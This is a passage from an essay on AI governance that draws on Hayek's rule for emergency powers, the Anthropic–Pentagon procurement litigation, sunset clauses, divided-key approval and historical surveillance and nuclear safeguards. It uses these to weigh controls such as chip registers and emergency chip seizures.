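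On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion, finding that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

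The department had a reasonable point about who should decide, since an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for how it defends the country. The appeals judges were also ruling on a procurement decision, not on whether any particular surveillance would be legal.

Even so, "any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because officials can interpret the law in secret. The phone records program had a court's approval for seven years, which gave officials good reason to call it lawful, until a government board read the same statute and disagreed. A contractual ban on mass surveillance does not depend on such interpretations, but it lasts only as long as the government wants that supplier, and the government can look for another.

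### Hayek on who declares an emergency

Hayek accepted that a free society may need emergency powers. In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), he wrote that governments had always used emergencies as a pretext for eroding the safeguards of liberty, and that whoever holds the powers can easily make sure the emergency continues. His remedy was to have an assembly declare the emergency and hand the powers to another body. The assembly could not use the powers itself, but it could take them back at any time.

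Under this rule, an assembly loses power by declaring an emergency, so it is unlikely to invent one, and the body that gains the power can't prolong it. Ancient Rome had a similar arrangement, in which a consul named someone else as dictator for no more than six months. It worked for centuries, until Sulla and then Caesar took the office without a fixed time limit.

India's 1975 emergency shows what the rule is meant to prevent. The president signed the proclamation on the advice of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who then exercised the powers. Parliament, which her party controlled, approved it afterwards. Two separate institutions are therefore not enough if one person leads both.

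Applied to AI, Hayek's rule would bar the people who judge a project dangerous from taking over its chips. Independent investigators could report on the danger, a legislature or court could authorize a suspension, and a separate agency could carry it out. A pivotal act violates the rule completely, because a single laboratory would declare the emergency, use force and decide when to stop. MIRI's draft is a little better because its emergency chip limits lapse after thirty days, but the two governments that can extend them would also do much of the enforcement.

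### Expiry dates, divided keys and judges

A sunset clause makes a power expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. The phone program's authorization had a short one, and the court renewed it about thirty times between 2006 and January 2014. If each renewal had carried an independent 10 percent chance of refusal, the program would have had only about a 4 percent chance of lasting that long, so the real chance of refusal must have been much lower. Congress also extended the underlying law twice. Hitler's Enabling Act of 1933, which let his government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years, but a parliament with no opposition renewed it.

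A sunset clause can still give opponents a chance to end a power, if they know how the government is using it and are free to object. In 2015, when the law used to collect phone records in bulk was about to expire again, Congress ended the bulk collection. By then Snowden had made the program public, the oversight board had reported on it, and members had to defend their votes to people who knew what those votes would allow.

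Divided keys require several bodies to agree before anyone can use a power. Suppose each keyholder would wrongly approve 20 percent of improper requests and wrongly refuse 10 percent of genuine ones, and that they make their mistakes independently:

| Approval needed from | Improper requests that succeed | Genuine requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 20% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 3% |
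| All three | 0.8% | 27% |

Requiring all three keyholders to agree nearly eliminates abuse but would leave more than a quarter of real emergencies unanswered. Requiring any two of the three leads to both less abuse and fewer unanswered emergencies than relying on a single keyholder. The two-of-three rule would suit a power to seize chips, where failing to act could be fatal. Requiring all three would suit something like switching on a network of cameras, where abuse is the greater worry.

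The figures depend on the keyholders being independent. The phone program needed approval from the executive, the court and Congress, so it formally had three keys already. But all three relied mainly on what the intelligence agencies told them, and some members of Congress may not have understood what they were renewing. Keyholders who rely on the same source provide little more protection than a single keyholder would.

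Court review has the same weakness. The secret court heard only from the government. No judge published a full explanation of why the phone program was legal until August 2013, after the leak. Former judges told the oversight board that they were comfortable hearing only the government when it wanted to watch a particular suspect, but that they would have made better decisions about whole programs if someone had argued against the government. The board proposed a panel of outside lawyers to do this, and Congress adopted a version of the proposal in 2015.

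Judges may also fail when people need them most. In April 1976 India's Supreme Court ruled four to one that people detained under the emergency could not challenge their detention. An AI court would therefore need its own technical experts, a lawyer to argue for the developer or the public, and a duty to publish its reasons. It would also need to exist before an emergency, since a frightened government is unlikely to create a strong one.

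### Which controls spread

The cases are few, and they differ in so many ways that no single feature can explain the results. Some patterns are still fairly clear:

| Control | What officials tracked | Could the people or states affected refuse? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's sterilization drive | Individuals | Rarely | Tripled in a year, then ended after an election |
| China's one-child policy | Individuals | Rarely | Outlasted the problem by decades |
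| US phone records | Nearly all callers | No, because it was secret | Ended two years after a leak |
| Stasi informers | Individuals | No | Lasted until the regime fell |
| Nuclear safeguards | Uranium and plutonium | Yes, at a political cost | Expanded by agreement |
| Chemical challenge inspections | Weapons and factories | Not legally | Never used |

The controls that stayed limited dealt with objects that inspectors could use for little else. A government can't use a log of the country's plutonium to find out who attends opposition meetings, but it can use a list of everyone's phone calls. Limiting what officials collect is therefore safer than letting them collect everything and forbidding them to misuse it.

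Nuclear inspectors also deal with governments, which have lawyers, diplomats and armies, and which can object if an inspector goes too far. A scientist under suspicion has none of these. This suggests that a treaty should give AI researchers some of the protection that states already have, such as a lawyer at every interview and the right to appeal to a court outside their own government's control.

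A register of large chip clusters would have most of the features that kept nuclear safeguards narrow. It would count machines belonging to organizations that can defend themselves, and other countries could check the count. It would lose that advantage if inspectors also recorded who used the chips and what they asked the AI. MIRI's research restrictions would lack those features, because officials would track people under a definition that the same officials could widen.

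Narrow controls can miss secret work. Nuclear inspectors who kept to declared sites missed Iraq's secret program, and a chip register would probably miss some hidden AI projects. Governments could reduce that risk by adding specific powers after a failure, as the IAEA did in 1997, and by asking each country to consent to them, but this would work only if people survived the first failure.
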